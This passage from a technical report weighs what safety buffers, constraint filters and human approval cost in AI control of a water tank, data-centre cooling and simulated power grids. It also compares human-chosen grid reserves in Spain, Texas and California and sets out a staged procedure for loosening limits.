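Only the comparison with the same controller measures the cost of the buffer, since the other two measure the effect of the AI. A supplier will probably prefer to quote the €307 figure.

The utility also has to test both versions under the same conditions. It can do this by replaying each recorded day in a simulator, once with the buffer and once without, and changing nothing else. Mushkani's load-shedding simulation likewise held the total amount of power cut constant. The replay should include pump failures and burst mains, even if the recorded years had none, because most of the buffer's benefit comes on those days.

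Breaches are too rare for the utility to get a reliable rate by counting them, so it has to estimate their probability, as it did when sizing the buffer, and multiply that by the loss from a breach. It should also record how deep each breach was and how long it lasted, since a tank that dips just below its hard limit for ten minutes does less harm than one that runs dry.

### The price of robustness

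Optimisation researchers call the benefit that a plan gives up in order to withstand errors its price of robustness. As a share of the planned saving, it is:

price of robustness = (saving without buffer − saving with buffer) ÷ saving without buffer

If the controller used all 8,000 m³ above the tank's hard limit, it would plan to save €400 a day. But this plan brings the tank down to exactly the hard limit if the forecast is right. The town is as likely to use more water than forecast as less, so the chance of a breach is 50 percent. With a loss of €50,000 per breach, the account looks like this:

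| Buffer | Planned saving per day | Price of robustness | Chance of a breach | Expected loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €400 | 0% | 50% | €25,000 | −€24,600 |
| 1,396 m³ | €330 | 17% | 1% | €500 | −€170 |
| 1,854 m³ | €307 | 23% | 0.1% | €50 | €257 |

The price of robustness and the net value both rise down the table. A manager who saw only the first three columns would choose no buffer, which is by far the worst option.

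The 1 percent buffer is the easiest to misjudge. It would cut the utility's electricity bills by about €120,000 a year, but three or four breaches would cost about €180,000.

The €400 is also an unfair standard, because the utility would have to know each day's demand in advance to save that much on average without breaching the limit. The gap between €400 and what a careful utility can save is therefore mostly the cost of uncertain demand. The claim that Spain bought four times too much reserve relied on the same kind of comparison. A fairer standard is the best result the utility could achieve with the forecasts it has.

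The price of robustness can also be zero. The figures above assume that the pumps can refill the tank during the cheap hours. In the limit-override example, the pumps supplied only 250 m³ an hour more than the town used, so they could add only 1,500 m³ to the tank in a six-hour cheap period. The utility could save at most €75 a day, and a buffer of up to 6,500 m³ would cost it nothing. The utility should check whether something else is already limiting the savings before it argues about the buffer.

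### Finding the best buffer

Each cubic metre added to the buffer gives up €0.05 a day. It also prevents a breach on the days when the forecast error would have used exactly that cubic metre. The buffer should grow until the two are equal:

€50,000 × *f*(*b*) = €0.05

Here *f*(*b*) is the probability density of an error of size *b*, or roughly the chance that the error falls within that one cubic metre. For normal errors with standard deviation *σ*, *f*(*b*) = *φ*(*z*)/*σ*, where *φ* is the standard normal density and *z* = *b*/*σ*. With *σ* = 600 m³, this gives:

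*φ*(*z*) = 0.05 × 600 ÷ 50,000 = 0.0006

The solution is *z* ≈ 3.61, so the best buffer is about 2,160 m³. It saves €292 a day and has an expected loss of €8 a day, for a net value of about €284 a day. If the controller took the tank to its buffered limit every day, a breach would occur about once every 18 years.

The utility should be wary of such a precise answer, because the inputs are much less certain than the arithmetic. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

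| Assumption | Best buffer | Net value per day |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2,160 m³ | €284 |
| A breach costs €500,000 | 2,520 m³ | €267 |
| Forecast errors are half as large | 1,140 m³ | €339 |
| Forecast errors have fat tails | 3,370 m³ | €174 |

The best buffer size depends little on the cost of a breach. A loss ten times larger adds only about 350 m³, so residents and managers who disagree about the harm may still agree on the buffer. The distribution of the errors matters much more. If the errors had fat tails and the utility kept a buffer of 2,160 m³, the arrangement would be worth only €85 a day. The utility would expect €284, and it might be years before a breach exposed the mistake.

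Making the buffer too small also costs far more than making it too large. With normal errors, a buffer 1,000 m³ larger than the best one costs €42 a day, while one 1,000 m³ smaller costs about €1,260. A utility that is unsure of its figures should therefore choose the larger buffer.

The table also shows that halving the forecast errors would add €55 a day, or about €20,000 a year, which is far more than the utility could gain by trimming the present buffer.

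### What waiting for approval costs

Suppose that electricity is cheap for six hours a night and the pumps have to run at full capacity throughout to refill the tank. If the utility waits 15 minutes for somebody to approve the schedule, it loses 15 of the 360 minutes, and about 4 percent of the saving, because it has to pump the missing water at the higher price. With the 0.1 percent buffer, the delay costs about €13 a day, or €4,700 a year.

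The cost depends on how much spare time the pumps have. If they needed only five of the six hours, a 15-minute wait would cost nothing. But if the pumps had no spare time and the answer took an hour, as in the nearly overloaded control room described earlier, the utility would lose 17 percent of the saving, or €51 a day.

A delay costs more when the opportunity is short. If a request would use the reserve between nine and eleven in the evening, an answer 15 minutes late loses an eighth of the saving, or about €3 of the €25 on a normal day and €125 of the €1,000 during a price spike. If a manager's time costs €60 an hour, a six-minute review costs another €6, about a quarter of what the request could save on a normal day. The controller should probably not send requests that would save so little.

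An approval is worth the delay, which costs €13, if it reduces the daily chance of a €50,000 breach by more than 0.026 percentage points. If that chance starts at 0.1 percent, the person approving would have to prevent about a quarter of the breaches, which only a careful reviewer is likely to do.

The utility can avoid most of this cost by having a manager approve the plan earlier, for example at eight for a plan that starts at eleven. Refilling also moves the tank away from the buffered limit, so it shouldn't need approval under the sorting procedure. If a utility loses 4 percent of its savings this way, the cause is probably an approval rule that is too broad rather than human oversight itself.

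### What Google's cooling figures can show

Data centres have the longest public record of AI control with measured savings, but most of the figures don't measure what safety buffers cost. Google's figures are the best known. Its original recommendation system saved around 40 percent of the energy used for cooling, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

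Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* that energy savings from the later system, which controls the cooling directly within limits set by operators, rose from 12 percent at launch to about 30 percent over nine months. They kept the AI within a narrower operating range for safety, accepting that this would reduce the savings, and planned to widen the range later. They also explain that operators had found the recommendations too laborious to carry out by hand, so approving each action also took staff time.

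The drop from 40 to 30 percent does not reliably measure the effect of the narrower range, because the two figures come from different systems at different times, and Google did not publish a test of the same controller with wide and narrow limits. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that other researchers criticised the 40 percent claim because it lacked peer review and nobody could reproduce it.

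The 30 percent figure also has a weak baseline. Gasparik and colleagues compared the AI with the sites' records from before AI control. The nine months covered several seasons, and cooling takes less energy in cold weather, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the AI's learning. They describe the operation as safe but give no count of breached limits. Google's account is good evidence that operators were willing to give up some savings for safety, but it gives little indication of how much.

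### A better experiment in two buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) used a much stronger design. Researchers from Google and DeepMind worked with the equipment company Trane to test AI control of cooling plants at a university and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Each test lasted three months.

The AI and the existing rules controlled the plant on alternate days, so both faced similar weather and weekly patterns of use. Luo and colleagues discarded the two hours after each handover, because the outgoing controller's decisions could still affect the results. They then sorted the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling demand, compared the AI with the rules only within each group, and weighted the groups by how much time the plant spent in them.

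The savings were 9 and 13 percent, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes to the university and the mixed-use building, respectively. Both are well below Google's 30 percent, but the sites differ, so the better method may not explain the whole gap. Trane had also tuned the existing rules before the test. The AI would probably have saved more against the neglected rules of an average building, but part of that saving would have been possible without AI.

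A water utility could copy most of this design, with two changes. A tank that ends one day low starts the next day low, so the utility should either begin each day from the same level or exclude the first few hours when it calculates savings. It should still count any breaches in those hours, because control is most likely to go wrong at handovers.

The AI in these buildings kept a buffer that varied with its uncertainty. Several neural networks predicted the effect of each possible action, and the controller rejected the action if

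average prediction + *α* × standard deviation of the predictions > limit

where *α* sets how cautious the controller is. Suppose that the limit on a water temperature is 7°C, *α* is 1 and the networks predict 6.5°C on average. The controller accepts the action if their predictions have a standard deviation of 0.3°C and rejects it at 0.6°C. If no action passed, the existing rules took over again.

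Luo and colleagues had tried to find suitable penalties instead, but found it very hard to get specific values from the people who ran the buildings. Even listing the limits was difficult. The final version had 59 limits on the AI's actions and 24 on the plant's measurements, and the limits on actions sometimes left no permitted action.

The AI met the limits on measurements most of the time, about as often as the old rule-based controller did. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and the researchers worked with Trane to revise those limits. A utility should count the old controller's breaches as well as the AI's. Otherwise it may blame the AI for a badly chosen limit, or credit the AI for an improvement that came from relaxing one.

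The savings were also smaller in hot weather and under heavy demand, when the equipment was close to full capacity and the AI had fewer choices. A trial in mild weather could therefore overstate the savings for the whole year, and it would miss the days when the buffer matters most.

### Later results from data centres

Meta has let AI set the airflow in one data-centre region since 2021. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports 20 percent less energy for the supply fans and 4 percent less water, with temperatures always within specification. The 20 percent applies only to those fans, so it can't be compared directly with Google's figure for cooling as a whole.

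The most detailed recent results come from a commercial data centre in China. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports on more than 2,000 hours of AI control there in 2024. The operator first let the AI control four of the cooling units in a room, then six, and finally all ten or eleven. The ratio of the cooling units' energy use to the servers' was 14 to 21 percent lower than under the standard controllers. Zhan and colleagues observed no breach of the temperature limits.

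The comparison has some weaknesses. The standard controllers ran on two days in May, chosen for their similar server load, while the tests with every unit took place in late October and November. The measure also leaves out the chillers. The AI saved energy mainly by slowing the fans and compensated by letting slightly more cold water through, which may have made the chillers use more energy. Zhan and colleagues expect this effect to be small, but a utility calculating its own savings should measure at the main electricity meter.

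The AI achieved these savings by coordinating the units better, not by reducing the buffer. In a two-day comparison in one room, the air reaching the servers was slightly cooler under AI control than under the standard controllers. An operator should look for this kind of saving first, because it doesn't require accepting more risk.

A buffer on fan speed also reduces the energy saving by less than its size suggests, because a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed. Slowing a fan by 20 percent saves 49 percent of its power, and slowing it by 30 percent saves 66 percent. If the servers could tolerate a slowdown of at most 30 percent, an operator who stopped at 20 would keep a third of the possible slowdown as a buffer and give up only a quarter of the saving.

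The savings are modest. In one room, the cooling units' average power fell from about 37 to 30 kW, while the servers used around 600 kW. Very few overheated servers would cost an operator more than that reduction saves.

Suppliers' figures need more caution. FLUIX AI (2026), which sells cooling software, announced savings of 0.4 MWh a day at a data centre in Tennessee, with no breach of service limits. The company modelled this saving, so it depends on an estimate of how much energy the old controls would have used. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator could save. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds that evidence from real deployments has fallen behind the development of new algorithms.

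Nobody measured how much efficiency was lost to the buffer in these deployments, because nobody ran the AI without limits on equipment that mattered. Zhan and colleagues came closest, on a testbed with 22 servers. Over six-hour runs, two learning methods used less energy than the others but let the air get too warm. The researchers' own method stayed below the temperature limit throughout and was presumably the most efficient of those that did. Because the methods used different algorithms, the gap in energy use reflects more than caution.

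### Constrained and unconstrained controllers on simulated grids

Simulators can run the version that no operator would allow. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PowerZooJax*, trained AI to decide which of 54 power stations should run on a simulated transmission grid, using demand data from Great Britain. One learner minimised cost alone. The other also paid penalties that grew for as long as it kept overloading lines or running short of reserve. Pan and colleagues compared both with two simple rules, one that starts the cheapest stations first and ignores the limits on lines, and one that keeps every station running:

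| Method | Cost per day | Half-hours with a reserve shortage | Half-hours with an overloaded line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained learner | £1.58 million | 7.3% | 35.5% |
| Cheapest stations first | £2.89 million | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| Constrained learner | £3.50 million | 0% | 5.9% |
| Every station running | £4.34 million | 0% | 3.5% |

The constrained learner costs 122 percent more than the unconstrained one, 21 percent more than starting the cheapest stations first, and 19 percent less than running every station. A company could present the same software as a saving or an extravagance, depending on the baseline it chose. The 122 percent figure is the least useful because the unconstrained learner overloads lines for 17 half-hours a day, and a grid operated that way would not keep running at a cost of £1.58 million.

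Dividing the extra cost by the number of violations it prevents is more informative. Moving from the unconstrained learner to the cheapest-first rule costs about £93,000 for each violation avoided. The next step, to the constrained learner, costs £171,000 per violation, and the step to running every station costs £708,000 per violation. As with the tank, the first part of the buffer is the best value. An operator would stop adding to the buffer when preventing another violation would cost more than the damage from it, but Pan and colleagues don't estimate that damage.

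Counting violations also understates the constraint's effect. The constrained learner overloaded lines about a sixth as often as the unconstrained one. Its total overload, by the researchers' measure, was about 140 times smaller, so most of its remaining violations were evidently minor.

Even so, the constrained learner never met its target of zero violations. When Pan and colleagues reduced the capacity of every line to 85 percent, the learner overloaded lines in 16 percent of half-hours. The comparison is also not perfectly controlled, because the two learners used different training settings.

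A constraint doesn't always make operation safer or more expensive. In another of the simulations, AI reduced or postponed customers' electricity use to cut the energy lost in a local network. The constrained learner lost 25 percent more energy than the unconstrained one and had about 50 times as many voltage violations. Pan and colleagues explain that violations became so rare during training that the learner had little to learn from. Lower demand probably also reduces both energy losses and voltage problems, so there was little conflict between the two goals. In a third simulation, with batteries and solar panels, the constrained learner again did worse on both measures.

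The local-network result also shows how counting only energy losses can leave out the greater harm to customers. The unconstrained learner reduced losses by about 1 MWh a day by cutting customers' use by about 17 MWh.

### Adding a filter to the same controller

A filter's effect is easier to isolate than a penalty's because the same trained controller can be run with and without the filter, whereas a penalty changes what the AI learns. Malik made this comparison on a simulated grid after disconnecting a line. Without the filter, the grid lasted an average of 50 out of 200 steps, and its most heavily loaded line reached 121 percent of its limit. With the filter, which rejected about 24 actions per run, the grid lasted 158 steps, but the most heavily loaded line still exceeded its limit, peaking at 114 percent.

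The filter made less difference on a larger grid, where every version lasted the full 200 steps. It lowered the peak loading of one two-level controller from 98 to 87 percent, but a simpler controller peaked at 88 percent without one. A utility should test a filter under both failures and ordinary conditions, or it may conclude that the filter does nothing. Malik doesn't report operating costs, so the experiment measures only the benefit. The paper still contains a note about replacing its placeholder figures, so its numbers call for some caution.

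*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* describes a direct comparison of the two approaches in data centres. One AI was first trained to imitate existing controls, and its actions were then corrected before they took effect. This led to far fewer temperature violations than adding penalties to the AI's reward, and it still saved substantial power. The result supports using a separate filter for the tank, although the imitation training may account for some of the improvement.

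*Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2025) reports one of the lowest costs for a constrained controller. The AI managed batteries on two simulated grids and satisfied every constraint in all 500 test scenarios. Its costs differed from those of an exact optimisation by an average of 5.2 percent on the smaller grid and 2 percent on the larger one. This gap mainly measures how closely the AI imitates an exact calculation, rather than what the grid's limits cost, because an exact optimisation of this kind normally respects those limits too. The paper nevertheless presents the gap as a minimal price for guaranteed safety.

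As with the operators' drills, 500 scenarios without a breach are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6 percent, even if the scenarios are a fair sample of real conditions. At that rate, the tank's expected loss would be €300 a day, cancelling nearly all of the savings. To show that the risk was below 0.1 percent, the utility would need about 3,000 scenarios without a breach.

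## What extra buffers have cost on power grids

People chose all the buffers described here, using conventional software and their own judgement. Grid operators in Spain, Texas and California held more capacity ready than their markets would have provided. The cases therefore show the cost of caution, not of AI control. But a utility that gives its AI controller a larger buffer will face similar arguments about the bill. In Spain, the published figures for a single policy differ by nearly €2 billion.

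### Why Spain keeps more gas plants running

Two days after the blackout of 28 April 2025, Red Eléctrica, Spain's transmission grid operator, began keeping more gas-fired power stations running than would have run under market scheduling alone. This policy is widely known as *operación reforzada*, or reinforced operation.

The extra plants help control voltage, and their spare ability to hold it down is the buffer. On a mild, sunny day, lightly loaded lines raise the voltage, and other equipment has to lower it by absorbing reactive power (power that flows back and forth without doing useful work). A running gas plant can adjust how much it absorbs from moment to moment, which Spain's wind and solar plants generally did not do at the time.

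On the day of the blackout, the schedule included six gas plants, four nuclear reactors and one coal plant, according to Spain's energy and competition regulator, CNMC (2025). By October, more than 20 thermal units were running every day, some because the market had selected them and others because of reinforced operation. El Correo's *El refuerzo del sistema tras el apagón ya supone un sobrecoste* (2025) attributes this figure to Beatriz Corredor, chair of Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia.

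El Periódico's *Red Eléctrica mantendrá sus medidas especiales ‘antiapagón’ hasta 2026* (2025) reports that electricity companies see the extra plants as proof that Red Eléctrica scheduled too few on the day of the blackout. Red Eléctrica says it needs the extra plants because it can't trust other companies to meet their voltage obligations.

The cost arises after the daily auction, which selects the cheapest plants for the next day. If the grid can't run safely with that selection, Red Eléctrica orders some plants to start and others to cut their output, corrections known in Spain as technical restrictions. Plants that start receive the price they bid. That price averaged €165 per MWh in 2025, compared with €65.26 in the daily market (Red Eléctrica, 2026). Consumers pay the cost through their bills.

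Technical restrictions were already becoming more expensive before the blackout, as Spain added wind and solar power. They cost €724 million in 2021, €2,057 million in 2024 and €3,347 million in 2025. Reinforced operation accounts for only part of the 2025 figure, and the size of that part is disputed.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Concepción Sánchez, Red Eléctrica's director of operation, told a parliamentary inquiry that reinforced operation had cost €783 million up to August 2026. La Nueva España's *Red Eléctrica cifra en 783 millones la 'operación reforzada' tras el apagón* gives €516 million for 2025 and €267 million for 2026. But in early July, the electricity industry and CEOE, Spain's main employers' confederation, had already complained of an extra cost of €2,680 million, according to Economía Digital's *El sector eléctrico y CEOE critican un sobrecoste de 2.680 millones*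 (2026).

The larger figure almost certainly includes much more than reinforced operation. The industry groups publish a running total of what all system-operation services cost. This had reached €2,940 million by 15 July, according to OKDiario's *Los españoles pagaron hasta julio 200 millones extra en la factura* (2026). At about €200 million a fortnight, the same total would have stood near €2,680 million in late June. (OKDiario's headline adds to the confusion by giving €200 million as the extra cost since January, when it appears to be the cost of all these services in the first half of July.)

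| | Red Eléctrica | Industry groups |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | €783 million | €2,680 million |
| Period | 30 April 2025 to August 2026 | Probably January to late June 2026 |
| What it covers | Reinforced operation | Probably all system-operation services |

The industry and Red Eléctrica give similar totals when both count all the services. Europa Press' *Eléctricas y gran industria cifran en 4.750 millones el coste* (2026) gives the industry's total as €4,750 million by mid-November. Red Eléctrica puts the main services at €4,688 million by the end of October, and attributes less than €275 million of that, or about 6 percent, to reinforced operation.

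Some of the companies that complain about the cost also earn money from it. According to El Español's *Eléctricas y gran industria elevan a 3.360 millones el coste* (2026), the industry groups' observatory represents consumers and heavy industry, but also Aelec, the association whose members include Endesa, Iberdrola and EDP España. Red Eléctrica has its own reason to prefer a low figure, because it chose the policy.

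### What Spain would have done otherwise

Even if everyone counted only the cost of reinforced operation, they would still need to agree on how Red Eléctrica would have run the grid without it. The company's published figures don't include that alternative schedule, and the company rejects direct comparisons with 2024 because the system keeps changing. That objection is fair, but it leaves outsiders without a baseline they can check.

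The choice makes a large difference. For technical restrictions in 2025, three alternatives give:

| Assumed alternative | Extra cost in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Costs stay at their 2024 level | €1,290 million |
| Costs keep rising by €444 million a year, the average from 2021 to 2024 | €846 million |
| Red Eléctrica's own estimate of operation without reinforcement | €516 million |

The first two rows include four months before the blackout and any change in generators' bid prices, so they don't isolate the policy's effect. The third may isolate it, but nobody outside the company can verify the calculation.

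Fernández Gómez and Mosquera López, in *El coste de la “operación reforzada”*, cite an estimate by the consultancy NERA that reinforced operation had cost about €1 billion up to January 2026, nearly twice Red Eléctrica's figure for 2025. Using monthly data, they also find that restrictions added €7.21 more per MWh after the blackout than before it. At Spain's annual consumption of about 240 TWh, this would be €1.7 billion a year. Their statistical model includes only whether a month came before or after the blackout, so it can't separate reinforced operation from changes in gas prices, rainfall or demand, and they acknowledge that the result doesn't establish the cause.

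EY's *Servicios de operación del sistema eléctrico en España* (2026) finds a much bigger jump in the cost of all operation services, from €6.83 to €20.41 per MWh, or about €3.3 billion a year. EY's baseline is a long average starting in 2019, when these services cost very little. This is a poor baseline because the cost was already climbing before the blackout, so the comparison counts years of earlier growth as an effect of the blackout.

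Replaying the same days with and without the extra plants, as for the water tank, would give a better estimate. Arnedillo, Rabinovich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cómo trasladar los costes de las restricciones técnicas a los consumidores* that this is difficult even for the grid operator, Red Eléctrica. Some scheduling decisions are unavoidably subjective because the company hasn't reduced everything that matters about the grid to a formula. It could avoid part of the problem by recording, whenever it adds a plant for reinforced operation, which plants it would otherwise have run.

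### Red Eléctrica's reply in October 2026

The dispute returned after the regulated household tariff rose by €15.03 per MWh in September 2026. Some newspapers blamed reinforced operation for €9.86 of the rise. Red Eléctrica (2026) replied that it creates no extra costs and keeps the system secure at the lowest cost. According to Xataka's *La luz subió en septiembre*, the company put the cost of reinforced operation at €8.8 million for the month and attributed the €9.86 to adjustment services as a whole. It added that generators, not the company, set the prices.

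The distinction between one policy and all adjustment services is correct, but a necessary buffer still has a cost, and it can be worth buying even if running without it would cost less.

The figures in the reply also seem inconsistent. Xataka reports that the September cost came to 2 cents a day for a typical household. But if €8.8 million were spread over about 20 TWh of monthly consumption, a household using 300 kWh a month would pay less than half a cent a day. Red Eléctrica has given the same 2-cent figure for January to October as a whole, so Xataka or the company may have mixed up the periods.

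### Higher bills and wasted resources

Consumers' bills for a buffer cover both the resources it uses up and transfers to power plant owners. Suppose a gas plant receives €165 per MWh and spends €110 of that on fuel, carbon permits and starting the plant. Consumers pay the full €165, but the country uses up only €110 of resources, because the other €55 is a transfer to the plant's owner.

The resource cost also depends on what the gas plant replaces. If it replaces solar power, which costs almost nothing to produce once the panels are installed, the extra resource cost is close to €110. If it replaces another gas plant with costs of €80, the extra cost is €30.

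Corredor has similarly observed that the cost of reinforced operation is a transfer to generators that have been required to control voltage since 2000. This doesn't help consumers, but it means that cutting the price may sometimes be better than cutting the buffer. In 2025, the energy that Red Eléctrica moved through technical restrictions rose by 47 percent and its cost by 63 percent. At the 2024 cost per MWh, the total would have been about €320 million lower, so around a quarter of the increase in cost came from higher prices rather than more energy.

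Gross and net payments are also often confused. A study for the research institute Fedea found that Red Eléctrica's changes to plant schedules cost €5.4 billion gross between late June 2025 and late June 2026, according to Libertad Digital's *El apagón de 2025 agrava el precio de la luz* (2026). Consumers paid €4.16 billion after income from the changes that rebalanced the system was subtracted. Even the net figure includes generators' profits, so it doesn't measure the resources used.

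Some resource costs don't appear in these bills. Many of the gas plants are about 20 years old, and their designers did not expect so many starts. TecnoAndroid's *Red Eléctrica respinge la manutenzione di oltre cento centrali* reports that up to 35 percent of Spain's combined-cycle gas capacity had been unavailable at times since the summer of 2026. Red Eléctrica objected to maintenance plans at more than a hundred power stations, but the companies refused to postpone the work. If heavy use is causing the breakdowns, the buffer is wearing out the equipment that provides it. The water utility could have the same problem if keeping more water in the tank meant running an old pump every night.

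The industry groups also want Spain to recover these costs through regulated charges. CNMC has made no progress on this a year after the government's request, according to El Español's *Competencia no logra avanzar en el traslado del coste* (2026), while Portugal already includes some of them in its network charges. The change would mainly affect who pays and how predictable the bill is, but it could also reduce the cost a little. High voltage is often worst when demand is low, so an hourly surcharge may discourage people from using electricity when more demand would help.

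### A buffer without a definition or an end date

Reinforced operation is not one of the four modes defined in Spain's operating procedures, which are normal, alert, emergency and restoration. Fernández Gómez and Mosquera López add that Red Eléctrica has never formally declared it or published technical criteria for when it applies and how long it lasts. Electricity companies argue that it has no legal basis, according to El Español's *Las eléctricas rechazan el tope al gas* (2026).

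In November 2025, Red Eléctrica (2025) gave three conditions for ending the policy. Authorities had to approve and implement all the new rules, engineers had to understand the abnormal oscillation that preceded the blackout, and companies had to comply with voltage control requirements. None of these conditions sets a numerical threshold, so if a company met its obligations 95 percent of the time, nobody could tell whether that was enough.

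The conditions for ending the policy have also changed. Redeia (2026) told its shareholders that the policy would last until the approved measures were in place and there was "greater certainty" of compliance. Sánchez has since described the conventional plants' compliance as very good, and told parliament that 275 renewable plants that couldn't provide voltage control at the time of the blackout now do. Sánchez says the remaining obstacle is that national rules still don't cover how quickly voltage may vary. The old rules only required it to stay between 380 and 435 kV.

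Red Eléctrica has some reason for caution. In late September 2025, with the extra plants running, it warned CNMC of rapid voltage swings that might disconnect many generators at once, even though the voltage was still within its limits. A fixed end date might have removed the buffer too early. A rule could instead require a review, with the option of keeping the buffer.

According to its *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026), CNMC renewed some of its temporary emergency measures every two weeks until January 2026, then extended them on condition of a review within a year. The report also recommends setting thresholds for acceptable voltage volatility and asks for more openness about how Red Eléctrica decides how many conventional generators it needs. With that information, an outsider could begin to judge whether the buffer was still necessary.

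Reinforced operation's falling share of costs is also hard to interpret, because there is no published rule for which plants count. It fell from 15 percent of the cost of technical restrictions in 2025 to 8.6 percent in the period to August 2026, while the total kept rising. Red Eléctrica may be running fewer extra plants, or it may now treat some of them as part of normal operation.

### Texas and the price of holding plants back

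In June 2023, ERCOT introduced the ERCOT Contingency Reserve Service, which pays for capacity that can respond within ten minutes. The reserve protects the grid against sudden plant failures and errors in forecasts of demand, wind and solar power. At first, the software that dispatches power stations every few minutes couldn't use this capacity until control-room staff released it.

ERCOT's independent market monitor estimated that the service caused more than $12 billion in excess costs that year. The monitor said ERCOT held too much usable capacity out of the market, so prices rose as though Texas were short of power. The consultancy Aurora instead attributed the high prices mainly to weather and plant outages.

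Both explanations can be partly right, because heat and a larger reserve reinforce each other. Consider these invented prices per MWh:

| | Reserve available to the market | Reserve held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mild day | $30 | $35 |
| Very hot day | $100 | $1,000 |

On the hot day, releasing the reserve would lower the price by $900, and milder weather would lower it by $965. Either could be called the main cause, and the two effects add up to more than the whole price. But a grid operator can't change the weather, so only the $900 figure helps it decide how much reserve to hold back.

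Texas also shows how far payments can differ from resource costs. If consumers used 70,000 MWh in that hot hour and bought all of it at the market price, the extra $900 per MWh would cost them $63 million. If holding back 2,000 MW only meant replacing it with plants that cost $100 per MWh more to run, the extra resources would be worth $200,000, about 0.3 percent of the extra payments. The rest would go to generators, including many not involved in the reserve.

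The $12 billion therefore isn't a measure of wasted fuel and equipment. It also isn't what households paid that year, since many Texans have fixed-price contracts and their suppliers buy much of the power in advance. Sustained high prices can still reach those households when they renew their contracts. They can also lead investors to build power stations that Texas doesn't need, which would eventually turn a transfer of money into waste.

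The reserve had benefits too. On 6 September 2023, ERCOT declared an energy emergency but avoided ordering rolling blackouts. Judging the service fairly would require estimating how much more likely blackouts would have been with a smaller reserve, or with the same reserve released earlier.

In 2024, ERCOT adopted a trigger that lets staff release some of the reserve when the market has been short of power for ten minutes, without waiting for a more serious emergency. In December 2025, it began selecting energy and reserves together every five minutes, so the software can now move capacity between the two according to their value, within limits that people set beforehand. This keeps the buffer but should reduce the chance that prices signal a shortage while usable plants stand idle.

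### California's adjustments to the demand forecast

In California, operators can create a buffer by raising the demand forecast. If they expect demand of 40,000 MW but worry that solar power will fade faster than predicted, they can enter 41,500 MW. The market software then arranges another 1,500 MW of imports and generation.

Operators make most of these adjustments before the evening, when solar output falls and demand stays high. The market monitor's annual reports from the early 2020s describe average forecast increases of more than 1,000 MW in the busiest evening hours, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Operators add much less to the forecast in the final five-minute market, so the extra capacity is available to cover shortfalls.

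The adjustments tend to raise prices in the earlier markets and lower them in the final one, where they leave more supply. If the grid operator arranges 1,500 MWh of imports for one hour at $90 per MWh and the five-minute price turns out to be $60, the imports cost $45,000 more than they would have at the five-minute price. Part of this is the cost of a real precaution, because the imports might prevent a shortage on another evening. But the raised forecast also affects the price of other energy sold in the earlier market, so total payments can change by more than the cost of the extra 1,500 MWh.

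Operators can create this kind of buffer quickly and adapt it easily to the weather, but it is hard to audit because the forecast no longer shows what they expected. If demand comes in at 40,000 MW, the forecast appears to be wrong by 1,500 MW even though the original prediction was exactly right. An explicit reserve would keep the prediction separate from the precaution.

Staff at the water utility could create a similar hidden buffer by adding 500 m³ to the AI controller's demand forecast every evening. The tank would be fuller, but engineers who later used those forecasts to measure errors would get the wrong figures. They might then enlarge the official buffer to allow for errors that their colleagues had added. The software should therefore save the original forecast, the adjustment, the reason for it and the name of whoever made it.

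### What a cost report needs

A useful report on an extra buffer has to state the alternative, estimate the harm avoided and explain when the buffer will end. It should also separate higher payments from resources used, since people may want to address them differently.

The harm avoided is usually the hardest part to estimate. Red Eléctrica's €783 million covers 16 months, or about €590 million a year. If another blackout would cost €2 billion, the extra gas plants would have to lower its annual probability by about 29 percentage points to pay for themselves. If it would cost €10 billion, they would have to lower it by about 6 points. Both blackout costs are only illustrative. The parties would have to argue about how likely another blackout is, how much damage it would do, and how much the extra plants reduce the risk. Using resource costs instead of payments would lower both thresholds.

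The water utility could write a much shorter report. Suppose that the tank nearly runs dry one night, and engineers suspect that the standard deviation of forecast errors has risen from 600 to 800 m³. They temporarily enlarge the buffer by 1,000 m³:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alternative | The same controller with the usual buffer of 1,854 m³ |
| Cost | €50 a day in lost electricity savings |
| Harm avoided if the suspicion is wrong | About €50 a day |
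| Harm avoided if it is right | About €500 a day |
| End condition | After 90 nights, return to 1,854 m³ unless the standard deviation is above 700 m³ |

The larger buffer is worth about what it costs if the engineers are wrong and ten times its cost if they are right, so it makes sense while they investigate. The report also commits the utility to a measurement that can change the decision. Without that measurement, the extra 1,000 m³ could stay for years because nobody wanted to be responsible for removing it.

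## Reducing a buffer as evidence improves

Operators often enlarge a buffer after a scare, but they may also learn that it is larger than necessary. Suppose the water utility installs a better demand forecast, which appears to cut the standard deviation of the errors from 600 to 500 m³. The buffer for a 0.1 percent risk would then shrink from 1,854 to 1,545 m³, and the utility would save about €15 more a day. But if the forecast is no better than the old one, the smaller buffer carries a 0.5 percent risk, five times the target. The utility therefore has to test the smaller buffer before relying on it.

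### A sequence for loosening limits

1. **Run the AI without letting it act.** Each night the AI makes a plan with the smaller buffer, while the pumps follow a plan with the full one. The software has to simulate the tank's level, because the real tank never falls as low as the AI's plan would take it.
2. **Permit small, reversible actions.** For example, the AI may use 100 m³ of the buffer at noon, when the pumps can replace it long before the evening.
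3. **Compare forecasts with outcomes.** Engineers check whether the standard deviation is really near 500 m³, and whether it stays there on cold or stormy nights.
4. **Reduce the buffer for a trial period.** The buffer falls to 1,545 m³ for one winter, with an end date and a manager's recorded risk acceptance.
5. **Restore the buffer automatically if a stated measure worsens.** If the standard deviation over the last 90 nights exceeds 550 m³, the software returns to the full buffer without waiting for a meeting.

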